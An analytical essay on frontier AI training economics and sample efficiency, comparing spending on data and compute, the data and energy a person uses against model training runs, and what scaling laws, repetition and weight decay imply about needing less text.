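Estimates of spending on RL environments differ widely. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC, which invests in the industry, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and would increase that three- to fivefold going into 2026. Even a fivefold increase would leave Anthropic well short of $1 billion. The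 smaller figure is better evidence of what Anthropic had bought by then, because it is an estimate of signed contracts, whereas the larger one comes from a report of a discussion.

| Spending on | Who paid | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's expert work | Model developers | First half of 2026 | about $560 million |
| Scale AI's data services | All its customers | 2024 | $0.87–1.4 billion |
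| Pirated-books settlement | Anthropic | One-off | $1.5 billion |
| All bought data | Mostly about five AI companies | 2025 | over $10 billion |
| Compute | Anthropic | 2025 | $7.3 billion |
| Compute | OpenAI | 2025 | about $17 billion |
| Compute | Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

*Feeding the machine* reports the estimate, from investors and industry insiders, that the industry spent over $10 billion on data. This looks high, because Mercor earned less than $614 million in all of 2025 and Scale AI, then one of the largest sellers, expected $2 billion. Other data companies, licenses and environments would have to account for about three quarters of the total. But even if the estimate is right, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than twice as much on compute as the whole industry spent on data.

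*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing the revenues of data-labeling companies with what it calls the marginal cost of training compute. The result depends largely on which compute costs are counted. Human data may well cost more than final training runs, but it costs much less than research compute. Scale AI's revenue in 2024 was $870 million according to Bloomberg, or over $1.4 billion according to SemiAnalysis. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs that year and $5 billion on research compute. Scale AI also had many customers besides OpenAI, so OpenAI paid only part of that revenue.

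Compute spending has been growing at least as fast as data spending. Anthropic's is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Mercor expects its annualized revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, a little under three times its level at the start of the year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, by Epoch AI's count, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027.

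A developer can also get expert-quality data without hiring experts, by training on the outputs of another company's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax's low non-compute spending may therefore understate what its data cost to produce, since other companies had already paid part of that cost.

### Reinforcement learning buys data with compute

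Because a model's successful attempts at a task serve as training data, reinforcement learning lets a developer pay for examples with compute instead of people's time. What a success costs depends on how often the model succeeds:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, about as many as the coding agent in the previous section. At 2 operations per parameter per token, each attempt takes 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so assume 10% utilization. An attempt then takes about a thousandth of a GPU-day and costs about 6 cents.

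| Chance of success | Compute cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $0.12 |
| 1 in 100 | $6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $6,000 |

A worked solution that takes an expert two hours, at $50 an hour, costs $100. On these assumptions, letting the model keep trying is cheaper as long as it succeeds at least about once in 1,700 attempts. Below that rate, the developer should buy some human solutions, train the model on them until it succeeds more often, and then go back to generating attempts. Developers therefore need both human solutions and model attempts, and expert work is most valuable on tasks that models can barely do.

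The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu allow for utilization as low as 1% in reinforcement learning, which would make each attempt ten times as expensive. Checking the attempts also costs money. A program can check a mathematical answer or test computer code almost for free, but a legal memo needs a scoring guide that somebody has to write and a second model or another expert has to apply. Where no reliable checker exists, developers can generate more attempts but can't reliably tell which are good.

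Once a developer owns an expert's task and checker, it can also reuse them for its next model, but that model will need fresh attempts. If a task costs $100 to write and each model makes 1,000 attempts at it, at a compute cost of about $60 per model, the compute for two models costs about $120, more than the expert's work.

This trade-off between human labor and compute is hard to see in company accounts. Denain and Wu count generating synthetic data as R&D compute, so if a lab produces a million successful attempts on its own chips, the cost goes in the compute bill, but if it buys a million examples from a supplier, the cost goes in the data bill. The supplier's price may also include a lot of compute. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, though salaries there presumably exclude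 the contractors, who receive most of Mercor's revenue.

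## People and models compared as learners

By adulthood, a person has taken in roughly 200 million tokens of language, and their brain has used about 3,500 kWh of energy. Training a frontier model takes around 100,000 times as much text, and the largest runs use nearly 100,000 times as much energy. The gap in computing operations is much smaller, probably a few hundredfold, though estimates of how many operations the brain performs vary by a factor of 10,000.

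### Data, energy and operations

The figure of 200 million comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, which over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years makes 210 million words, or 300 million tokens at 0.7 words per token. Recordings suggest that he is about right. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded infants' homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. One child heard roughly 10 million tokens a year, which would add up to 200 million tokens over twenty years.

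DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as a person takes in. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a consistent range of four or five orders of magnitude. If the largest models now train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, the top of Patel's range, the gap is a millionfold or more.

The energy comparison is the simplest, because the brain's power hardly changes with what it is doing:

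20 W × 175,000 hours = 3,500 kWh

At 31 kWh per GPU-day, that is as much energy as 114 GPU-days. Grok 4's estimated 10.25 million GPU-days are 90,000 times as many.

Operations are harder to compare, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does. He started from the 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals that cross the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) each second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal. That gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. His central figure was 10<sup>15</sup>, about the peak speed of a single H100. Over 20 years:

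10<sup>15</sup> × (6.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds) = 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations uses about 160 times the estimated number of operations a person's brain performs in its first 20 years. The table gives each model's training as a multiple of those 20 years, using the chip time and operation counts from earlier sections.

| Training run | Text | Energy | Operations |
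|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78,000 | 11,000 | 60 |
| Any run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s | – | 26,000 | 160 |
| Grok 4 | – | 89,000 | 800 |

DeepSeek-V3 is no longer a frontier model, but it can write working code and pass university exams. It trained on 74,000 times as much text as a person takes in, yet it used only five times as many operations, based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation. Using the data gap to estimate how much computation a better method would save therefore gives a figure four orders of magnitude too high in DeepSeek's case.

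The two gaps differ because the brain does far more computation per token than a model does. Dividing 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations by 200 million tokens gives about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> per token, whereas Llama's training took 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The brain uses most of those operations for seeing, moving and everything else besides language. The language areas make up around a tenth of the cortex. If only their operations count, the brain still does over a hundred times as many per token as Llama's training did, but the gap in total operations grows tenfold, to a factor of 1,600 for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

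### How much of the energy gap is hardware

Energy is the number of operations multiplied by the joules each one takes, so the energy gap splits into two factors:

energy gap = gap in operations × gap in joules per operation

On Carlsmith's central figure, the brain uses 20 W ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> joules per operation. An H100 in a data center uses 3.2 × 10<sup>-12</sup>, or 160 times as much. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the two factors happen to be equal:

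26,000 ≈ 160 × 160

Half of the gap, in orders of magnitude, therefore has nothing to do with learning, and would remain even if the chips ran the brain's algorithm with the same number of operations. A comparison in GPU-days or gigawatt-hours mixes hardware efficiency with learning efficiency, which is why it makes the models look like such bad learners. Moving the same training run to Nvidia's Rubin chips, which do about 2 to 4.5 times as many operations per joule, would shrink the energy gap to a factor of between 6,000 and 13,000 without changing how efficiently the model learns.

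The split depends on the brain estimate, and not everyone accepts 10<sup>15</sup>. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks that even 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit on what human-level AI would need. He estimates that the brain's synapses carry at most 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second, and doubts that a program would have to imitate each one. For example, the cortex arranges its neurons in columns of about 100, and a programmer might be able to replace each column with one simple unit.

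| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | Gap in operations | Gap in joules per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup>, low end of Carlsmith's range | 16,000 | 1.6 |
| 10<sup>14</sup>, Byrnes's upper limit | 1,600 | 16 |
| 10<sup>15</sup>, Carlsmith's central figure | 160 | 160 |
| 10<sup>17</sup>, high end of Carlsmith's range | 1.6 | 16,000 |

The two gaps in each row multiply to about 26,000, because the brain's 20 watts and the run's 90 GWh are the same for every estimate of how much arithmetic the brain does. A lower estimate makes today's training methods look less efficient compared with the brain, and today's chips more efficient. On Byrnes's figure, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes at least 1,600 times as many as a human upbringing, and Grok 4's took 8,000 times as many. On the highest estimate of the brain's arithmetic, the gap in operations nearly disappears.

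One objection to Byrnes's figure is that GPUs are bad at the kind of computing brains do. Most neurons are inactive at any moment, while a GPU is fastest when it multiplies full blocks of numbers. A GPU that simulated the brain synapse by synapse might need 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, mostly to multiply by zero. Byrnes replies that nobody needs to simulate synapses, since software can reach the same result in whatever way suits the chip. That may be true, but no such program exists yet, so his estimate partly assumes the discovery that the efficiency argument is supposed to support. Carlsmith's central figure similarly depends on someone finding the right software.

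The energy gap also depends on how much of the energy used to support the learner is counted. The brain's 20 watts excludes the rest of the body, much as a chip's 700 watts excludes the building that houses it. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 97 watts, or about five times the brain's power, while the equivalent multiple for an H100 is 1.8. Counting the whole body cuts the gap for Grok 4 from a factor of 89,000 to about 18,000. Counting all the energy that Americans use, including fuel and industry, cuts it to about 200, since Ostrovsky's town of 4,000 people uses as much energy in a year as 200 Americans use in 20 years. Counting all of this energy is reasonable when comparing the burden on the energy supply, but it makes more sense to exclude uses such as driving and home heating when judging how well a brain learns.

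### Models trained on what a child hears

A model trained on trillions of tokens differs from a child who hears millions of words in so many ways that the ratio between the two amounts is hard to interpret. Researchers can remove one difference by giving a model only as much language as a child gets. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, says that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but that OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, becomes a "nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

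Frank's group has trained models on even less data. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used transcripts of videos recorded from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. The transcripts totaled 2.8 million tokens. The researchers trained GPT-2 and a newer design from scratch on them, then tested both models with pairs of sentences, one right and one wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

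On grammar, the larger GPT-2 scored 67% when trained on all the data and an average of 55% when trained on a single family's. On knowledge of the world, such as which events are plausible, it scored 50%, and more data made no difference. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversation at home may contain too little about the wider world. The models did better with larger amounts of dialogue between children and adults that GPT-4 had invented. Their scores rose steadily as the amount grew from 10 million to 200 million tokens, perhaps because the invented dialogues covered more situations than the families' conversations did.

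However, these models were trained on much less language than a child hears. The 2.8 million tokens from 20 homes are about what one child in the Raviv recordings heard in three or four months. The transcripts also give no view of the things the family was talking about, such as the kitchen or the dog. The low scores show that this much text is too little for GPT-2, but not how GPT-2 would compare with a child given the same amount.

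Raviv and colleagues came much closer to a child's full input. They recorded 15 American families through the first 1,000 days of a child's life and have analyzed eight of them, with 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio and 6 to 27 million words per child. They trained a separate model for each child, starting from random parameters and using the speech day by day in its original order, without any text or list of words. One part of the model learned to divide sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit from those before it.

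After about 15 months' worth of recordings, the model for a child the researchers call Coral could tell apart 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. By 24 months' worth, it had learned nearly all of a standard list of 649 early words, about as fast as Coral's parents had reported Coral learning to understand them. Across the eight children, the models reached each vocabulary milestone within 22 days of the child on average. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in *Science*.

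On this one skill, the models needed no more data than a child, but they had to go over it many times. At the end of each day, the researchers replayed speech from that day and earlier ones, and Coral's model learned well only with a total of 25 to 30 exposures a day. With one to five, it struggled to learn words. Coral heard up to eight hours of speech a day, so 25 exposures would mean up to 200 hours of listening. Either a child's brain replays what it has heard much faster than real time, or it learns more from each hearing.

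With only 30% of each day's speech, Coral's model learned 80 of the 649 words, and with 10% it learned none. As far as anyone knows, a child who hears less speech doesn't fall behind nearly that sharply, so the model may be less robust to reduced data than a child, even where their learning curves match.

The match between the curves is also less impressive than it sounds. The researchers adjusted three settings for each child, including the amount of replay, so the timing matches partly because they fitted it. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech, which is easier to learn from. Finally, the parents reported whether their child understood a word, whereas the researchers counted a word as known once the model had correctly predicted its sound in 15 places, which it can do without understanding what the word means.

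In an earlier experiment, reported by Scientific American, a model from New York University did learn to connect words with things, using 61 hours of footage from one child's head camera. Neither that study nor Raviv's tested whether a model could learn grammar from a child's experience and then use it in conversation.

According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), most models trained on child-sized collections of text go through them 3 to 10 times. A model that reads 100 million words 10 times has processed a billion, so the size of the collection understates how much training the model had. The analysis treats this repetition as an unfair advantage over an infant, who hears everything once.

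### Sight, sound and conversation

Frank lists three things that could explain children's advantage: concepts they already have, input from several senses, and the social, interactive nature of what they hear.

The case for the senses is that a child's 200 million tokens of language arrive together with an enormous amount of sight and sound. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a well-known estimate in 2024. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours a child spends awake in the first four years:

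(2 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × 10 × (5.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

On these figures, the child has 57 times as much data as the 20 terabytes he allowed for a language model's text.

LeCun's figure is probably too high. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each optic nerve fiber carries about 10 bits a second instead of 80, and the two eyes see mostly the same scene. With both corrections, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes by the age of 12. The text figure also needs correcting, because the largest published collections have grown to 40 trillion tokens. Text is predictable, so each token carries only about 4 bits of information, and these collections contain around 20 terabytes. On these estimates, the child's visual input is about 15 times the size of a frontier text corpus.

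Patel estimates a much lower total, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from all the senses by adulthood. A hundred billion tokens is about 240 per waking second, or about 4,000 bits per second at 16 bits per token, compared with 12 million bits per second from the eyes in the corrected estimate. The disagreement is over how much of the signal to count. Most of what a child sees is unchanged from a second earlier, and a good video compressor would discard nearly all of it. Many frontier models also train on images and video, so a fair comparison would include that data in the models' total.

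The volume of visual data can't be what makes people learn so quickly, because people blind from birth usually grow up just as intelligent as anyone else. This is better evidence than any of these totals. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up over 99% of sensory input, though he admits that the calculation is disputed. If he is right, a blind child gets less than a hundredth as much sensory data as a sighted child. That would be well below the size of a frontier text corpus, while the sighted child's total is 15 times the size of the corpus.

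Patel makes the same argument about deaf people, who he says take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. This version is weaker, because a deaf child in a signing family can get as much conversation as a hearing child. Blind and deaf people also learn from more than text. They handle objects, move around and notice the results of what they do, which may teach them a lot in relatively few bits. The argument therefore rules out only explanations based on the quantity of data.

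Interaction may matter more. A child can ask what a word means, try it out and be corrected, whereas a model in pretraining trains on whatever text comes next, even if it is the thousandth page on a subject it has already learned. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from examples that target what the learner doesn't yet know. Reinforcement learning gives models feedback on their own mistakes, but so far it has taken hundreds or thousands of attempts per task.

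### What evolution could have supplied

A common defense of the models is that evolution pretrained the brain, so a newborn is like a finished base model and childhood is only fine-tuning.

The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and the genome is too small for evolution to have written their strengths into it one by one. Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome would fit in about 0.75 gigabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and a four-letter alphabet needs only 2 bits per letter. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits each, nearly 900 times as much.

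The genome could still have supplied a very good way of learning. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model itself, and small changes to it can make training succeed or fail. Patel thinks evolution found the brain's equivalent of hyperparameters, the settings that control training, and of the loss function, which defines what counts as an error. Inborn drives such as curiosity, hunger and interest in faces could direct a child towards useful experience without taking up much of the genome. The genome argument therefore rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model, but it is no reason to think the brain's learning method is easy to find.

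It is sensible to compare a training run with one person's lifetime, and the research that produced the training method with evolution. Some people instead add the computation that evolution used to the human total. One rough estimate is that evolving a brain like a bee's took 10<sup>38</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations, at least a trillion times as many as a frontier training run. By that standard, models are more efficient than people. But evolution also produced the people who design the models and write their training text, so its computation counts toward both.

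Patel's second reply doesn't depend on the genome. If pretraining only gives a model what evolution already gave people, the model should then need about as little teaching as an educated adult to learn a new skill. An adult who already programs doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, yet AI developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single office skill.

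### What a learner already knows

Many of the most dramatic comparisons are between a person with years of experience of the world and an untrained network. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 971,000 human games of StarCraft II, about 18 years of play, and then on an estimated 13,300 years of games against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year, but starts out knowing what soldiers, walls and ambushes are.

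Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes, monsters and a key, then removed the clues people use to recognize things. In one version, plain blocks replaced the recognizable objects. Others hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar objects look different, or rotated the picture so that gravity seemed to pull sideways. Most single changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual clues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Players wandered almost at random, and many ended up memorizing which moves had worked.

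Most of the changes barely affected a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller version of the game, since it had no prior knowledge that keys open doors. It did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike. The people kept some advantages even in the hardest version, because they still knew how to steer a character and expected objects to stay where they were.

The experiment shows that a person's speed on a new task comes largely from earlier learning, so comparisons that count only the hours spent on the task are unfair. It doesn't explain how people acquired that knowledge within a single childhood, on the 200 million tokens and 3,500 kWh given above. Accounting for prior knowledge can narrow the gap on one game, but it doesn't change the lifetime figures.

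Driving is a similar case. A 16-year-old who takes 20 hours of driving lessons has already been awake for about 93,000 hours, and a fair comparison counts both. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is over 300 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking life. This is consistent with Patel's estimate that the remaining gap is three or four orders of magnitude. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which at the same speed is only about 70 times the teenager's experience, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Neither total measures exactly how much data the software needed, since companies train on a selection of what their cars record.

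Part of the driving gap comes from the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and smaller models generally need more examples. The companies also want their cars to drive more safely than a teenager, so the models have to learn from accidents too rare for any one driver to have seen.

Byrnes's version of the argument avoids most of these objections. He imagines giving an AI system 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could then drive like a person, because if one could, someone would have done it by now, as it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. One possible answer is that the model would be too large for a car or too expensive to train, and that nobody has had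 a reason to try. That is plausible, but until somebody runs the experiment, Byrnes's point remains the strongest evidence from driving that people learn in a way that current systems can't copy.

Models can learn quickly from information in their prompts. A frontier language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, or call a new software library after reading the manual once. It picks up the pattern as it reads, through the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to the others, and its parameters don't change. Once pretraining has supplied the background, a model can need as few examples as a person. But the model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it and puts it back into the next prompt, whereas a new employee remembers the office's conventions and builds on them for years.

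The comparison also has to account for breadth of knowledge, since a frontier model covers more law, medicine, chemistry and Portuguese than any one person knows. If it took a thousand specialists to match that breadth, and nothing they had read or heard overlapped, together they would have taken in 200 billion tokens, still 75 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3 or Llama. Breadth could then explain up to three of the nearly five orders of magnitude between a person's intake and a model's. This estimate is generous, because the specialists would in fact share most of their childhood and schooling, and each of them can do things that the model can't.

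### A trained model and a working adult

Once trained, models compare much better with people on energy use. The median chat reply from a large model takes about 0.31 Wh, enough to run a brain for 56 seconds. A person typing a reply of the same length, 210 words, at 30 words a minute would need seven minutes.

| Task | Model | Person's time | Brain only | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply of 210 words | 0.31 Wh | 7 minutes | 2.3 Wh | 11 Wh |
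| Fixing a software bug | 13–830 Wh | 1 hour | 20 Wh | 97 Wh |

The hour allowed for fixing the software bug is an assumption. The model's figures include the rest of the server, and for the chat reply the building as well, so the energy used by the person's whole body is the better comparison. The person would also need a computer and a lit room. For short writing, the model uses a small fraction of the person's energy. For programming, the two use about the same amount when the server is busy, but an agent with a server to itself uses over eight times as much as the programmer and may also fail to fix the bug.

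Counting a share of the training energy makes the model look even better. If Grok 4's training energy is spread over a year of ChatGPT's traffic, the model's reply takes 0.65 Wh. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years can spread the 3,500 kWh used in learning over 80,000 hours, or 44 Wh per hour. That adds 5.1 Wh to a seven-minute reply, bringing it to 7.4 Wh for the brain alone. Even if research and failed experiments multiplied the model's training energy by ten, its reply would take 3.7 Wh, half as much as the person's.

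A company trains a model once and can then run millions of copies that don't age, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. The difference is greatest for rare skills. Tens of thousands of children have studied full-time at Go schools in the hope of becoming professionals, and almost all of them failed. DeepMind's MuZero reached a higher level in a single training run.

The brain's low power use also matters less when measured in money than in energy. Byrnes notes that a computer drawing 20 kW, a thousand times as much power as a brain, would use only about $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kWh. But 20 kW is enough to run 16 H100s and cover their share of the building's power use, and renting those chips would cost around $32 an hour.

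## Whether larger models or better methods can replace data

A larger model needs less text to reach a given level of performance, but the standard scaling law implies that even an infinitely large model would need only seven to nine times less. Better training methods have cut the need for text by up to about 13 times in experiments with small models, usually by using far more compute. Both savings are tiny compared with the gap between models and people. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were each trained on 75,000 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood.

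### The Chinchilla law

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with one formula, now known as the Chinchilla law after a model they built to test it:

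*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the error from having only *N* parameters, and *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the error from seeing only *D* tokens. *A* and *B* are fitted constants, and the exponents α and β set how fast each error shrinks. DeepMind's fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024 to 0.35 and 0.37. With the corrected β, ten times as much text cuts the data error by a little more than half.

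### An infinitely large model

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against tokens, since by the 6*ND* rule the budget fixes their product. Making the model 1% larger lowers the parameter error by about α percent of itself, and the 1% less text that this leaves room for raises the data error by about β percent of itself. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

α × *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

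The parameter error is therefore β/α times the data error. If the model now grows without limit, its parameter error vanishes, and the data error can rise by the same amount without changing the loss. Writing *D*<sub>∞</sub> for the text that the infinite model needs:

*B*/*D*<sub>∞</sub><sup>β</sup> = *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*D*/*D*<sub>∞</sub> = (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

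The largest possible saving depends only on the exponents, not on the constants *A*, *B* and *E*. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) refitted the law to their own training runs, which used a different text collection and models with 14 to 600 million parameters. Their exponents differ considerably from those of both earlier fits but give nearly the same maximum saving.

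| Fit | α | β | Saving in text with an infinite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7.0-fold |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5-fold |

Most of the saving in text comes from the first increases in model size, and further savings soon take a lot more compute. The next table uses the 2024 exponents and starts from a model of the best size for its compute budget. The compute column is the factor by which the model grows divided by the factor by which the text shrinks.

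| Growth in model size | Saving in text | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7-fold | 1.15 times |
| 10 times | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 5.2-fold | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.2-fold | 160 times |

*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that the size of the brain, which some people use to explain human learning, can't explain it alone. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large, and by the scaling law that would cut its need for text about fourfold. Patel rounds the limit for an infinite model to a factor of ten, but he estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The arithmetic supports him, since dividing 75,000 by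 7 or 8.5 still leaves a factor of about 10,000.

### Where the law is a poor guide

The factor of seven to nine applies only to a model trained at the best split. Developers train small models for heavy use on much more text than the split calls for. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the usual recommendation at 20 tokens per parameter and the practice for small models at up to 2,000. Such a model has a large parameter error and a small data error, so a bigger model has more to gain. If a model has trained on *m* times the best amount of text for its size, the saving becomes:

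(1 + *m*<sup>β</sup> × β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

For *m* = 10, the saving in data is about 29-fold with either the 2022 or the 2024 exponents. For *m* = 100, the case of 2,000 tokens per parameter, it is 140- to 180-fold. With that saving, an infinitely large model could use about 100 billion tokens to match a small model trained on 15 trillion. This is a much larger saving than Patel's factor of ten, but 100 billion tokens is still around 500 times what a person takes in.

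Applying the law to something like the brain also requires a long extrapolation. DeepMind's models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, mostly in a single pass. None of those runs tested what a model with 100 trillion parameters would learn from 200 million tokens, which is closer to the brain's situation.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the Chinchilla law fails when text is scarce and models train on it many times. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens, and tuned the number of passes for each combination. Because the law adds separate errors for limited model size and limited data, it implies that a shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount. In the experiments, the increase was greater for larger models.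 Having less text barely raised the loss of small models, because they couldn't make use of the extra text.

Xu and colleagues replaced the sum with a formula that links the two errors. When fitted to the smaller amounts of text, it predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. This weakens the exact figure of seven to nine but supports Patel's broader point. Even in the new formula, the loss of an infinitely large model has a floor that depends on how much text it has seen, and ten times as much text lowers the avoidable part of that floor by only a quarter.

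A scaling law also describes only one training method. A better method could lower the constant *B* or raise the exponent β, so that training on the same text would give a lower loss at every model size.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to need less text is to train on it more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text lowered the loss almost as much as the same number of fresh tokens, but that further repetition quickly became less useful. Repeated text takes no more compute than fresh text, so a developer could replace up to three quarters of its training text with repeats.

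The rule of four passes probably doesn't hold at every scale. Qin and colleagues gave each repeated token a value between 0, for useless, and 1, for as good as fresh. They then measured this value in runs with up to 64 passes. It fell as the passes added up, and it fell faster for larger models and for models that already had plenty of text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula puts the most that unlimited repetition can achieve at these levels:

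| Parameters | Most that the text can be worth, as a multiple of its size |
|---|---|
| 600 million | 5.0 |
| 3 billion | 3.1 |
| 70 billion | 1.6 |

Only the first row lies within the range of their experiments, which already took more than 250,000 H100-hours. They extrapolate that four passes is best only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that frontier models should be trained with fewer.

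Qin and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases. A small language model wrote these by turning each document into a table, a list of questions or some other format. Paraphrasing beat plain repetition for small models with little text, but Qin and colleagues expect it to stop working for models of 7 billion parameters or more with ample text. Their compute figures don't include the compute used to write the paraphrases.

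### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute has been growing fourfold a year. Kim and colleagues therefore asked how well a developer could do with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens, about as many as a person takes in by adulthood.

With ordinary settings, more compute soon stopped helping. After too many passes over the training text, the models overfitted, which means they memorized it and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models kept getting better with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by shrinking every parameter slightly at each step. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The improvement continued even at 140 times the model size that the Chinchilla recommendation would give for so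 little text.

Averaging the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text worked even better. Together, three models of 300 million parameters had a lower loss than Kim and colleagues expected from a single model of any size. One explanation is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful clues in the text, and separately trained models rely on different ones.

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Best loss | Saving in text, extrapolated | Saving in text, measured |
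|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Strong weight decay, many models averaged | 3.17 | 5.2-fold | 3.75-fold |

The losses for the last two methods are estimates for infinitely large models, and the last row also assumes infinitely many of them. The measured savings are more reliable because they come from models that Kim and colleagues trained.

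Weight decay is one of the few changes here that reduce the text needed while adding almost no compute, though it helps mainly with models far larger than a developer short of compute would choose. Averaging models takes much more compute. The measured 3.75-fold saving in text came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each made 16 passes over the text, as the study's tuning rule suggests, the five made 80 passes in total. The same compute could have trained one such model on 16 billion fresh tokens.

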